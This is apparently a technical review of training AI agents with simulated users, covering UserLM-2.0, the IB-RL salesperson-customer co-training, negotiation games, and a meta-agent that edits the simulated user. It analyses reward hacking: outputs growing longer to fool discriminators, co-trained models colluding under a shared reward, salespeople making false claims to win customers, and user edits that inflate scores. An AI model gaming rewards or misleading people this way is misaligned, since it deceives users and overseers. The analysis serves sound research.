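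To see whether this happened, they ran each version of the discriminator on conversations from every stage of training. The retrained versions classified most earlier conversations as simulated, so old tricks stopped working. The simulated user kept learning to fool each new version, and its later conversations fooled the older versions as well. The distributions of message length and turn count stayed close to those of real users throughout, whereas with the fixed discriminator they kept drifting away.

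Experiments with other kinds of models support the approach. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a discriminator rewards a student model for imitating a teacher's answers. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

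Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, could examine the cause more closely because their discriminator used only eight features of an answer, including its length. With a frozen discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the experts' own. Regularly refitting the discriminator kept the average near 648 tokens. But when they removed length from the features, refitting made little difference. The trained model beat the original in 84.6% of comparisons with refitting and 83.7% without it. So refitting may matter mainly when a discriminator has an obvious weakness to exploit, and a discriminator that takes whole messages as input, as in UserLM-2.0, probably has several.

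*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the reward a discriminator gives depends on which of the model's outputs the discriminator trains on, and that keeping older outputs in its training data makes the reward more stable. This is a reason to mix in earlier conversations, as Gul and colleagues do.

A discriminator can also improve too quickly. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) warns that the model then gets no useful signal about how to improve. UserLM-2.0 could have this problem because its naturalness reward is all or nothing. If all eight conversations in a group get no naturalness reward, naturalness has no effect on their advantages, and training favours whichever conversation covers the most sub-goals and ends best.

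### What counts as a valid conversation

Gul and colleagues tested the finished model on 2,000 new tasks, with four conversations per task. They call a conversation valid if it has a quality score of 1, contains an end signal, covers at least 80% of the sub-goals, and passes a naturalness test by scoring at least 50% on one of three detectors. One detector specialises in the simulated user under test, another was trained on the output of all the simulated users in the study, and the third is Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

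By this definition, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulated user. UserLM-2.0's average coverage was 88.0%, and 71.8% of its conversations passed the naturalness test. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play the user, had a coverage of 79.7%, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed the naturalness test and 6.7% were valid.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. Gul and colleagues started from a model trained only by imitation, which already produced valid conversations 27.8% of the time. Longer tasks remain difficult. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 91% of the time with one sub-goal, 37% with five and 13% with seven. Real conversations counted as valid 80.2% of the time, so the measure is somewhat unreliable.

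Average coverage rose from 76.0% after imitation to 88.0% after reinforcement learning. This result is fairly convincing because the evaluation used a different, stronger judge than training did, so the gain would be hard to explain as a trick that worked only on the training judge.

The naturalness result is weaker. The pass rate rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 68.2% to 71.8%, and Gul and colleagues conclude that the model became more faithful to its task without sounding less natural. But to pass, text needs only one of three detectors to classify it as human. The average score on Pangram rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, while the score on the general detector fell from 50.7% to 36.1% and the score on the specialised one fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. Real conversations score 96.4% on the specialised detectors. A newly trained detector can therefore recognise UserLM-2.0 more easily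 than the model it started from, which suggests that UserLM-2.0 picked up some patterns that its training discriminators missed or learned to detect too late.

The test is also less strict than the reward about early endings. A conversation that ends after four of five sub-goals can be valid, because it has 80% coverage and an end signal, but it would have received the −0.2 penalty in training. The 46.2% may therefore include some conversations that ended early.

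### Removing parts of the reward

The versions trained on other rewards show what each part contributes. All the figures are percentages.

| Version | Coverage | Sent end signal | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.0 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| No naturalness reward | 90.4 | 56.2 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| No termination reward | 90.4 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 18.1 |
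| No coverage or termination reward | 89.8 | 30.3 | 81.2 | 19.0 |
| Fixed discriminator | 88.7 | 73.4 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Judge rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 91.6 | 80.7 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Judge picks the real conversation | 92.8 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 7.0 |

Every alternative produced fewer valid conversations than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning with an incomplete reward was worse than none, at least on this measure.

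Without the termination reward, the simulated user sent an end signal in 32.6% of conversations, about half as often as before reinforcement learning. Gul and colleagues don't discuss this result, but the reward formula may explain it. In this version, ending the conversation adds no reward and gives up any chance of raising another sub-goal, so the shortcut is to keep talking. The invented bicycle buyer with a turn penalty had the opposite incentive and did best to hang up at once. Since a valid conversation must contain an end signal, this version could not have scored above 32.6%.

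Coverage, however, stayed high even when it wasn't rewarded directly. Gul and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which can compare the messages with the goal summary and so rewards completeness indirectly.

Using a language model to judge naturalness worked badly in both versions, and the average message grew to as many as 400 words. Gul and colleagues conclude that such judges are ineffective and urge others to limit their use. That conclusion seems too general. Their judge was Qwen3.5-9B, which picked out the real conversation only 71% of the time, even with the best prompt they found. Wang and colleagues, whose simulated chat replies fooled people slightly more than half the time, used a 397-billion-parameter judge from the same model family. They also showed it the person's earlier messages and penalised replies much longer or shorter than the real one. The two studies differ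 in too many ways to say which of these choices mattered most, but a small judge without a length penalty isn't a fair test of the whole method.

### Goals with nothing to refuse

UserLM-2.0's goals are lists of things to ask about. They don't usually include a budget or a condition that an offer must meet, so the experiments can't show whether the model would refuse a bad offer. If a developer gave it the desk lamp task from τ-bench, it could mention the lower brightness and the AC adapter, accept the wrong lamp, send the end signal and still earn the full reward of 2.2, provided it sounded natural.

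At the same time, UserLM-2.0's reward doesn't encourage it to accept the wrong lamp. Unlike a simulated user that shares the agent's reward, it isn't rewarded when the agent succeeds, so it can't increase its reward by making the agent's job easier. If it agreed too readily, the likely causes would be the assistant model it started from or the people it learned to imitate. Adding the agent's success to the reward would bring back the incentive to make the agent's job easier.

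Gul and colleagues used the same agent, Qwen3.5-9B, in training and testing, and they note that a simulated user should also respond naturally to much stronger and much weaker agents. They didn't train an agent with UserLM-2.0, so it is not yet known whether more valid conversations produce better agents.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did run that kind of test with SFTUser-14B, the earlier simulated user that scored 14.1%. They trained one agent with it and another with a language model prompted to play the user, and asked 283 people to compare the agents with the untrained original. People preferred the first agent to the original 58% of the time. They preferred the second 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. SFTUser-14B was therefore useful for training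 even though most of its conversations would fail Gul and colleagues' test.

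## IB-RL: a customer and a salesperson trained together

Negotiation researchers trained both sides of a conversation together long before language models could take part in one. *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants* (English and Heeman, 2005) had a dialogue system and a simulated user learn at the same time how to agree on furniture for a room. *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies* (Georgila, Nelson and Traum, 2014) gave the two sides separate rewards in a game about dividing apples and oranges. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) moved to free text, but the models drifted away from human language when both kept learning, so the researchers froze one side. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which came out of ByteDance in August,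 went back to training both. It trains a simulated car buyer and a salesperson in the same conversations, with a separate reward for each.

English and Heeman had already faced the incentive to agree quickly when they trained two programs to choose five pieces of furniture together. Each program had private preferences, such as wanting a lamp if there was a red couch, and both received the same score: the quality of the finished room minus a penalty for the length of the conversation. They also tested a pair in which one side proposed and the other accepted everything. That pair finished in 11 moves, but its rooms scored only 33.6 on average, against 46.7 in 18.2 moves for the learned pairs. Accepting everything would have scored higher overall only if the penalty were more than about 1.8 points per move, and English and Heeman tried penalties of up to 0.5. Unlike the shared reward in the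 invented bicycle buyer example, which ignored the price, this one counted both sides' private preferences, so a simulated user lost points by not stating its own.

Learning is harder when the partner keeps changing. Even with a penalty of 0.1, only 63% of English and Heeman's training runs reached the top score. Georgila and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard method that assumes fixed surroundings, settled on a good strategy only when there was very little fruit to divide. Methods designed for several learners did better, but they needed a lot of random exploration at first. In *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methodologies in Two-Party and Three-Party Negotiation Dialogue* (2018), Xiao and Georgila checked whether strategies still worked with partners that had learned in a different way. They did, but these programs chose from a short list of moves and did not produce language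 that training could corrupt.

### How one round of training works

In the main task, a salesperson phones someone who has shown an interest in a car and asks to add them on WeChat, a messaging app, for follow-up. The customer's budget and concerns are private. Both models are versions of Qwen-3.5 with either 4 or 9 billion parameters (4B or 9B). They first learned to imitate about 50,000 transcripts of real Chinese sales calls, and then practised with 3,000 invented customer profiles. One round of reinforcement learning goes roughly like this:

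1. The two models hold conversations about the same customer profile, with four conversations per group.
2. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges each conversation separately for the salesperson and for the customer. For each role, the reward is 20% a score for individual turns and 80% a score for the whole conversation.
3. The training program computes group-relative advantages for each role, comparing the salesperson's rewards only with the salesperson's and the customer's only with the customer's.
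4. A token mask restricts each advantage to the words of the model that earned it.
5. Two separate optimisers, the procedures that turn advantages into changes of weights, update the two models. A further term in the training objective keeps each model close to the version it started from.

The separation in the third step matters because the two roles earn rewards of very different sizes. During training, the salesperson's reward was around 0.3 and the customer's rose to about 0.85. Suppose the salesperson earns 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in four conversations, and the customer earns 0.8, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9. If all eight rewards are normalised together, their mean is 0.575, so the salesperson's best conversation has an advantage of about −0.62 and the customer's worst has one of +0.80. Training would then discourage everything the salesperson did and encourage everything the customer did. If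 each role's rewards are normalised separately, the salesperson's best conversation has an advantage of +1.41. When Wang and colleagues normalised the rewards jointly, the share of test customers that the 9B salesperson won over in at least one of three calls fell from 89.6% to 78.8%.

Two further measures keep the training stable. In 70% of rounds, the current versions of both models practise together. In the rest, one model practises with an earlier version of its partner, drawn from a saved pool, so it can't rely entirely on the partner's latest habits. The customer also updates half as often as the salesperson, at a tenth of the learning rate. Without these measures, the salesperson's reward declined after about 25 rounds and it fell back on repetitive templates. Wang and colleagues stopped that run at round 39 of 90. Because they removed both measures together, the experiment can't show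 which was needed.

### Why the customer earns nothing from the sale

Wang and colleagues reward the customer for behaving realistically and deciding rationally, whatever the outcome of the call, so a believable refusal and a believable acceptance can both earn a high reward. Rewarding the customer for the salesperson's success or failure would bring back the incentives to agree at once or hang up.

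Wang and colleagues also trained the two models with a shared reward. The 9B salesperson then succeeded with only 38.0% of the test customers, compared with 62.8% before any reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to collusion, in which the two models settled into patterns that raised their shared reward without making the salesperson better at its job.

This may well be reward hacking by a simulated user, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell. Wang and colleagues don't publish the conversations or show how the shared reward changed during training, and they tested the salesperson with a different customer. The customer may have learned to agree too readily. The salesperson may also, or instead, have learned to make false claims that its customer accepted, since its hallucination rate (how often it made claims that conflicted with what it knew about the car) was 23.9%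 with the shared reward and 8.5% with separate rewards. The experiment shows that sharing a reward can make co-training worse than no reinforcement learning.

### A record of willingness and patience

At each turn, the customer replies and records what it is doing, such as asking a question, expressing a concern, agreeing to the contact or hanging up. It also records the stage of the call, from the opening to the decision, and scores its willingness and patience from 0 to 1 before and after the turn. Neither score may rise by more than 0.15 or fall by more than 0.20 in one turn.

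The record helps guide the customer's next decision, and the judge checks whether its scores are plausible. A rise in willingness from 0.2 to 0.8 must take at least four turns. If it happens in a single turn after a simple greeting, a program can catch the forbidden jump and the judge can identify it as unjustified. The instructions also forbid a customer with little interest from becoming very cooperative without good reason, and allow the customer to confirm adding the contact only after agreeing to do so.

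However, the published instructions, which are abridged, set no minimum willingness for agreeing. A customer could agree at 0.3, or raise its willingness by 0.15 a turn and attach a sensible-sounding reply each time. The judge would have to decide whether the salesperson had earned the increase. Because the customer writes its own record, training can teach it which scores the judge accepts as plausible, whether or not those scores explain its decisions.

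Wang and colleagues don't print the instructions that the judge used to score realism and rationality. The 18 scoring rules they do print are for a different simulated customer, played by GPT-5.5, which they used only for testing. Under those rules, for instance, a direct answer raises the customer's willingness by 0.05, and asking for the contact again after a clear refusal lowers it by 0.12.

### Did the customer hang up early or accept everything?

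Wang and colleagues do not report how often the customer they trained hung up early or gave an empty acceptance. They also do not report its agreement rate or conversation length at different points in training.

Early hang-ups would be particularly hard to catch with this reward. Many real people hang up on sales calls, so a judge that scores one conversation at a time may be right to call a hang-up realistic. A short call also gives the customer fewer chances to say something odd. The problem would show only in the overall rate, for example if the simulated customer hung up on 80% of calls and comparable real customers on 30%. Transcripts of real calls might provide the real rate, unless the researchers' filtering removed too many of the short ones.

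The changes in the two rewards during training give some indirect evidence. The customer's reward fell to about 0.63 early in training and then rose to about 0.85. The salesperson's rose slightly from 0.30 to 0.32, dropped to about 0.25, and then rose above its starting point. If the customer had learned to accept everything, the salesperson's reward should have climbed and stayed high, and if it had learned to hang up on everyone, the salesperson's reward should have collapsed. Neither happened. Wang and colleagues conclude that the customer became more realistic and harder to persuade. The customer's rising reward alone can't show that it became more realistic, because the reward would also rise if the customer learned to please the judge.

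Wang and colleagues also compared the customer's language at different stages of training, using a program that turns text into lists of numbers representing its meaning. Early and late versions had a similarity of about 0.74, and late versions were more similar to one another, at about 0.86. They take this as evidence that the customer explored different kinds of behaviour and didn't end up giving canned responses. But they averaged the numbers for each version before comparing them, and an average can't show how varied a version's replies are, so a customer that ended up repeating a few phrases could produce the same pattern.

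The better evidence is that the salesperson did well with a customer it hadn't trained with. It probably couldn't have learned to answer objections if its training customer had agreed to everything. A complete collapse is therefore unlikely, but the training customer could still have become moderately more likely to accept easily without anyone noticing.

### Testing with an unfamiliar customer

To measure how far a salesperson exploits its training partner, Wang and colleagues take the difference between its average reward with that partner and with other partners, and show that

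$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(R_1(\tau),\, 1 - \bar{w}(\tau)\big).$$

Here $R_1(\tau)$ is the salesperson's reward for conversation $\tau$, and $\bar{w}(\tau)$ is how likely that conversation is with the other partners, relative to the training partner. The difference is positive when the most rewarding conversations are ones that other partners would seldom have. For example, suppose that half of the training conversations use a trick that earns 1 but are only 0.2 times as likely with other partners. The other half earn 0.4 and are 1.8 times as likely. The average reward then falls from 0.70 in training to 0.46 elsewhere. (The formula requires that the other partners could give any reply the training partner could, even if they rarely do.)

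Co-training doesn't remove this problem, because two models can develop peculiar behaviours together. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each salesperson with customers played by GPT-5.5, which shared no weights, prompts or reward function with the training system. GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, three times each. The table gives the percentage of customers who added the contact in at least one, at least two or all three calls, and the salesperson's hallucination rate.

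| Salesperson | At least one | At least two | All three | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, imitation only | 62.8 | 22.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 9B, trained with a frozen imitation customer | 78.8 | 39.6 | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| 9B, trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the customer | 84.6 | 54.4 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| 9B, IB-RL | 89.6 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| 4B, imitation only | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| 4B, trained with a frozen imitation customer | 37.2 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
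| 4B, IB-RL | 53.4 | 13.6 | 1.6 | 28.6 |

IB-RL succeeds 89.6% of the time, against 84.6% for the best one-sided baseline, in which the salesperson is trained with a frozen customer. These figures count a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds, so they are higher than the success rate per call. Averaging the three columns gives that rate, which is 58.9% for IB-RL and 52.9% for the baseline. The improvement of about six points is still worthwhile.

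At 9B, IB-RL's hallucination rate is more than three times that of the model trained only by imitation, though lower than those of the two one-sided salespeople in the table. At 4B it is 28.6%, nearly three times the rate before reinforcement learning. The actual rates may be higher, because under the published audit instructions only direct contradictions of a known fact count as hallucinations, not details the salesperson made up where it had no information. Some of the additional successes may therefore come from customers who believed something false.

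Two human annotators read 200 of the test conversations to check whether the customer had really agreed. Each matched the recorded outcome 92.0% of the time, and both annotators saw no consent in only two of the 91 recorded successes. This shows that GPT-5.5, the held-out customer used to test the trained salesperson, had usually agreed when a success was recorded. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 had a good reason to agree. The check also didn't cover the trained customer, which Wang and colleagues didn't test with a held-out salesperson.

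### A game in which a poor deal beats none

The second task, Deal or No Deal, is easier to interpret because a program can calculate the rewards. Lewis and colleagues designed it for people. Two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. If the players don't agree on a division, both get zero.

In one conversation from Lewis and colleagues' paper, a person negotiates with a model over a book, a hat and three balls. The book is worth 3 points to the person, the hat 1 and each ball 2. To the model, the book is worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. They agree that the model gets the book and the hat, for 10 points, and the person gets the balls, for 6. Even the hat alone, worth 1 point, would have been better for the person than no deal.

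A player in Deal or No Deal can't score below zero, apart from a penalty that Wang and colleagues apply to invalid moves, so hanging up can't beat the average. It could for the bicycle buyer, who would lose by accepting a price of 130 with a limit of 100. But accepting a poor deal can still beat the average in Deal or No Deal. If four conversations earn 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training encourages the poor deal as well as the good one. This is most likely early on, when many conversations fail. Wang and colleagues' negotiators had no examples of this game to imitate and had to learn its rules from the rewards. Once most conversations end in good deals, a poor one falls below the average and training discourages it.

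Lewis and colleagues trained a negotiator with a frozen simulated partner. It reached agreement in 89.9% of conversations with that partner, but in only 67.3% with people. For a version that also planned ahead, the rates were 94.4% and 57.2%. People often preferred to get nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and training with the simulated partner had not prepared the negotiator for this. A simulated person rewarded only for points would probably learn to concede in some situations where a real person would walk away.

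### Two unequal negotiators

Wang and colleagues trained two 4B negotiators together from the same starting model. When the two reached a deal, the first obtained 0.442 of the value it would have got from taking every item, and the second obtained 0.770. These shares can add up to more than 1 because the players value the items differently. This gap alone does not show that the first had learned to give in.

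The first negotiator may have learned to concede, but that wouldn't be reward hacking. Its reward was its own points, so every concession reduced its reward. If the second negotiator insists on most of the valuable items, taking what is left can still be the best available choice. Suppose each can demand a lot or a little. Two high demands end without a deal, two low demands earn 6 points each, and a high demand met by a low one earns 8 and 4. The best reply to a partner that always demands a lot is to demand a little and get 4 points. Two models can settle into these roles through small differences early in training, without either of them gaming its reward.

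The two negotiators' results with other partners suggest that much of the inequality was specific to the pair. On agreed deals with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first negotiator obtained 0.459 and the second 0.559. With GLM-5.2, another held-out model, they obtained 0.494 and 0.562. The first still did somewhat worse, but the gap shrank from 0.33 to 0.10 or less. The two 9B negotiators were also unequal with each other, at 0.561 and 0.811, but were much closer with other models.

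To show that the first negotiator conceded too easily, one would have to compare the offers it accepted with an estimate of what it could have obtained by holding out, and the final shares don't contain that information. For example, an offer of 3 points is worth taking if the alternative is a 40% chance of 6, which is worth 2.4 on average, but not if the chance is 80%, which is worth 4.8.

### What the agreement rate leaves out

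The 9B negotiators did well with unfamiliar partners. The first of them reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98.4% of conversations. The best one-sided negotiator did so in 86.4%, although it had trained with DeepSeek. With GLM-5.2, which none of them had encountered in training, the agreement rates were 94.8% and 88.4%, respectively.

Yet a negotiator can reach more agreements by bargaining well or by giving more away. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, a negotiation benchmark, separate the two by writing the average utility as

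$$\mathbb{E}[u] = P(\text{deal}) \cdot \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{deal}].$$

The table's last column applies this to Wang and colleagues' results. Utility is again a fraction of what the negotiator would get by taking everything.

| Negotiator | Partner | Agreement | Utility when agreed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, IB-RL, first | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.4% | 0.575 | 0.566 |
| 9B, IB-RL, second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.7% | 0.617 | 0.572 |
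| 9B, one-sided | DeepSeek V4 Pro (in training too) | 86.4% | 0.612 | 0.529 |
| 4B, IB-RL, first | Its co-trained partner | 51.7% | 0.442 | 0.229 |
| 4B, IB-RL, second | Its co-trained partner | 51.7% | 0.770 | 0.398 |
| 4B, one-sided | Frozen 4B model (in training too) | 86.5% | 0.264 | 0.228 |

The first 9B negotiator made 14% more deals than the one-sided baseline, but its average utility was only 7% higher because its deals were slightly worse. Wang and colleagues are right that it didn't reach its high agreement rate by conceding too much, but the second negotiator agreed less often and had slightly higher average utility.

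In the 4B results, the agreement rate is a misleading measure of how well a negotiator did. The one-sided negotiator reached agreement in 86.5% of conversations and the first IB-RL negotiator in only 51.7%, but their average utility was practically the same because the one-sided negotiator got much less out of each deal.

The 51.7% agreement rate is also poor in itself. The two 4B negotiators had trained together, yet they agreed with each other less often than with DeepSeek, with which they reached agreement in 72.3% and 64.9% of conversations. The 9B pair had the opposite problem. They agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but with copies of themselves only about 71% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pair had adapted to each other's conventions, but stress that both also did well with held-out models.

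The paper uses the same self-copy test to argue that one-sided training generalises badly. The 9B negotiator trained with DeepSeek dropped from 86.4% agreement with its training partner to 46.2% with a copy of itself. But a copy of itself is an unusual partner, since two hard bargainers may fail to agree with each other. With GLM-5.2, the same negotiator reached 88.4% agreement, slightly more than with DeepSeek. The 9B negotiator trained with a frozen Qwen model is much stronger evidence against one-sided training. Its agreement fell from 89.7% with that partner to 59.6% with DeepSeek, and its utility on agreed deals fell from 0.758 to 0.322.

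Other studies find that language models often reach deals without gaining much from them. In *TERMS-Bench*, leading models nearly always close a deal when one is possible but differ considerably in how much they gain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. They secured 95.4% of the available gains, but only 66.2% after accounting for delay, because they took about three rounds where ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25.

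Training can also raise the agreement rate while making the deals worse. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate examples of bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning with a fixed opponent then restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal that made the negotiator worse off. They suggest an explicit penalty for accepting such deals.

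The telesales task has a similar difficulty, because nothing in a customer's profile determines whether the customer should accept the contact. Of the 500 test customers, 133 had shown an interest in a car only by accident. The 9B salesperson failed in all three calls with only 52 customers, so even if all 52 were accidental leads, at least 81 of the 133 agreed to the contact at least once. That may be good salesmanship, and adding a contact is a small commitment. GPT-5.5 also didn't agree to everything, since the weakest salesperson succeeded with only 4.8% of customers. But there is no way to count how many of the accidental leads who agreed should have refused.

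*TERMS-Bench* avoids this problem by including negotiations in which the most the buyer will pay is less than the least the seller will accept. Any agreement in these negotiations is a mistake, and the paper reports the rate of such agreements separately. A telesales test could similarly include customers whose private goals rule out further contact, and a negotiation task could let each player keep something of value if the talks fail.

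## Changing the simulated user while the agent trains

In IB-RL, the salesperson practises with only one kind of customer, so the two can develop habits that work only between them. Other methods also change the simulated user during training. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) trains a population of simulated users alongside the agent. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulated user's weights fixed and has an AI system edit the user's rules and settings. Both methods aim to give the agent better practice, but any change to the simulated user can also make it easier to satisfy, which raises the agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved.

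### Simulator collapse

Yu and colleagues start from mode collapse, a loss of diversity that leaves a language model giving much the same typical response each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the human judgments used to train assistant models. The people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, so the models learn to produce it.

When a model like this plays the user, the agent learns a narrow set of strategies that exploit the user's most common behaviour. Yu and colleagues call this simulator collapse and report that the resulting agents do poorly with unfamiliar simulated users and with real people.

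An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose an agent can either press for a quick yes or ask questions first. Pressing works on 90% of agreeable users and 10% of sceptical ones, while asking questions works on 70% of both. If a fraction $a$ of the users are agreeable, pressing has the higher success rate when

$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a) > 0.7, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a > 0.75.$$

A collapsed simulated user might be agreeable in 95% of conversations. Pressing would then succeed 86% of the time in training, so the agent would learn to press. If only half of real people are agreeable, pressing will succeed with 50% of them, although asking questions would have succeeded with 70%. The agent would have few chances to learn this in training, because about two-thirds of groups of eight conversations would contain no sceptical user.

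Yu and colleagues' first remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only how the simulated user's replies are produced. The model is prompted to list several possible replies with a probability for each, and the next reply is drawn from that list. When the agent offers the wrong lamp, a model prompted for a single reply might nearly always accept, but a list of several might also include a reply that questions the brightness and one that refuses.

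This method improved success with held-out simulated users by up to 9% over training with a single ordinary simulated user. However, the probabilities come from the model and may not match how often real people refuse. In the invented example, the agent would learn something different only if the method brought the share of agreeable users below 75%.

### A population of trainable users

The second remedy trains the agent with a population of simulated users whose weights also change, so the agent can't rely on any one user's habits. This raised the gain to 14%, and a study with real people found a similar improvement. Both remedies also kept the agent's strategies varied, whereas training with a single simulated user made them less varied.

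Yu and colleagues tested the remedies on three tasks. In Persuasion for Good, the agent tries to persuade someone to give to charity. In τ²-bench, it handles customer-service conversations. In CooperBench, it works with another AI coder, whose assignment may conflict with the agent's.

Training with a variety of simulated users isn't always enough to improve an agent much. Wang and colleagues also trained a salesperson with a pool of three frozen customers, played by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B. The salesperson won over 64.2% of the test customers in at least one of three calls, hardly more than the 62.8% before reinforcement learning. When trained with DeepSeek alone, it won over 84.6%.

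One possible reason is that mixing users makes the training signal noisier. Suppose an agent behaves the same way in four conversations, succeeding with two easy users and failing with two difficult ones. If the four conversations form one group, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1, even though only the users differed. These errors should roughly cancel out over many groups, but they slow learning. A developer can avoid them by comparing only conversations with the same user.

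Using a population of simulated users doesn't remove the incentives in their rewards either. If ten simulated buyers all share the agent's success score, and a deal at any price counts as success, each of them does best to accept 130 for the invented bicycle at once. They may learn to word their acceptances differently, but the agent still gets no practice with refusals. Variety among the users therefore helps against simulator collapse, but whether they accept emptily depends on how each one is rewarded.

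As with IB-RL, good results with held-out partners make a complete collapse into agreement unlikely, but they don't rule out that the trained users learned to end conversations early or accept proposals somewhat too readily. Persuasion tasks are riskier in this respect because the agent's goal is to get the user to give in, whereas in τ²-bench the agent usually fails if the customer accepts the wrong item.

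### An AI system that edits the user

Cai and colleagues describe their system, EAU, as the co-evolution of the environment, the agent and the user, but only the agent's weights change. A coding agent, called the meta-agent, supervises the training. In most of their experiments, it is Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. It reads the logs and transcripts at fixed intervals, identifies problems and makes a change while the run continues. It can adjust the simulated user, add intermediate rewards, shorten the conversations or alter the training settings. It also keeps notes for later runs and can abandon a run and start again.

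The most detailed records come from ColBench, a benchmark introduced in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). In the part that Cai and colleagues use, the agent has to write a Python function from an incomplete description. It has up to ten turns to get the missing details from a simulated collaborator, which can see a correct solution. Hidden tests then check the function. The collaborator must answer questions without giving the solution away, so its easiest mistake is to reveal too much.

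The collaborator is either a language model or a program with explicit rules, which Cai and colleagues call the symbolic user. The language model talks naturally but may reveal facts too early or make up an answer. The symbolic user interprets the agent's message and always gives the same response in the same situation. Separate settings control, for example, how many facts it reveals per reply and how often it volunteers one. The training program picks between the two at random, choosing the symbolic user with probability $\epsilon$.

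The meta-agent is allowed to change $\epsilon$, but left it at 0.5 throughout the two ColBench runs for which Cai and colleagues publish a log. This was probably fortunate, because the agent's success rate differed by 29 percentage points between the two forms of the collaborator. Raising the share of the easier form from 50% to 80% would have added 8.7 points to the combined score without any change in the agent.

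The mixture doesn't seem to help much without the meta-agent. Agents trained with the mixture alone solved 21.3% of ColBench tasks, compared with 20.0% for those trained with only the language model and 17.7% for those trained with only the rules. The first two figures vary by three or four points between repeated evaluations.

### Checks on each edit

Before an edit takes effect, a program checks that the new value lies within an allowed range. Edits that make the task harder also require the agent's recent success rate in training to be at least 80%. This rule blocked four attempts to change the maximum length of a conversation. Once the agent qualified, the meta-agent cut the limit from ten turns to six. The pass rate fell by 24.6 points, then rose by 17.7 points when the meta-agent restored the old limit.

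An edit that makes the task easier only has to stay within the range. This makes some sense, because a weak agent learns little from tasks it always fails. But the stricter check then doesn't apply to the edits most likely to inflate the score.

One such edit shortened the interval at which the symbolic user volunteers facts, from 10 to 5 in an allowed range of 0 to 10. The agent's measured success in training rose, but its question rate fell from 40% to 26%. The meta-agent reversed the edit. According to the log, the rise in success had masked the drop in questioning.

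This is the same danger as a simulated user that learns to agree, although it arises in another way. Let $S(\theta, u)$ be the success rate of an agent with weights $\theta$ and a user with settings $u$, and let $\theta'$ and $u'$ be the weights and settings some time after an edit. The change in the measured score has two parts:

$$S(\theta',u') - S(\theta,u) = \underbrace{S(\theta',u) - S(\theta,u)}_{\text{change in the agent}} + \underbrace{S(\theta',u') - S(\theta',u)}_{\text{change in the user}}$$

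Suppose an edit raises success from 50% to 60%, but the updated agent succeeds only 48% of the time with the old user. The agent has become two points worse, and the easier user has added twelve. Under a shared reward, training can make the simulated user easier by changing its weights. Here, an edit does so by changing a number in a file. The symbolic user has no reward to hack, but a meta-agent that kept every edit that raised the score would still gradually select for an easier user.

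Changing only the user can greatly affect an agent's success rate. In the τ-bench experiment by Phan and colleagues, the same agent's success rose by about 20 points when frontier models replaced real people, and fell by 16.0 and 14.9 points with two smaller Qwen models that hadn't been trained to play users. A simulated user can therefore be unrealistically easy or hard, and the agent's success with real people is a better guide to the right difficulty than its score with a simulated user.

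A developer could measure the second part directly by pausing the agent's training and running the same copy with the old and new users. At a success rate near 50%, 800 conversations with each user would give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference. Comparing scores during training is much less precise. When the meta-agent tried several values for the setting that controls how the symbolic user matches questions to facts, none of the changes in the score exceeded the noise, which Cai and colleagues put at 22.8 points.

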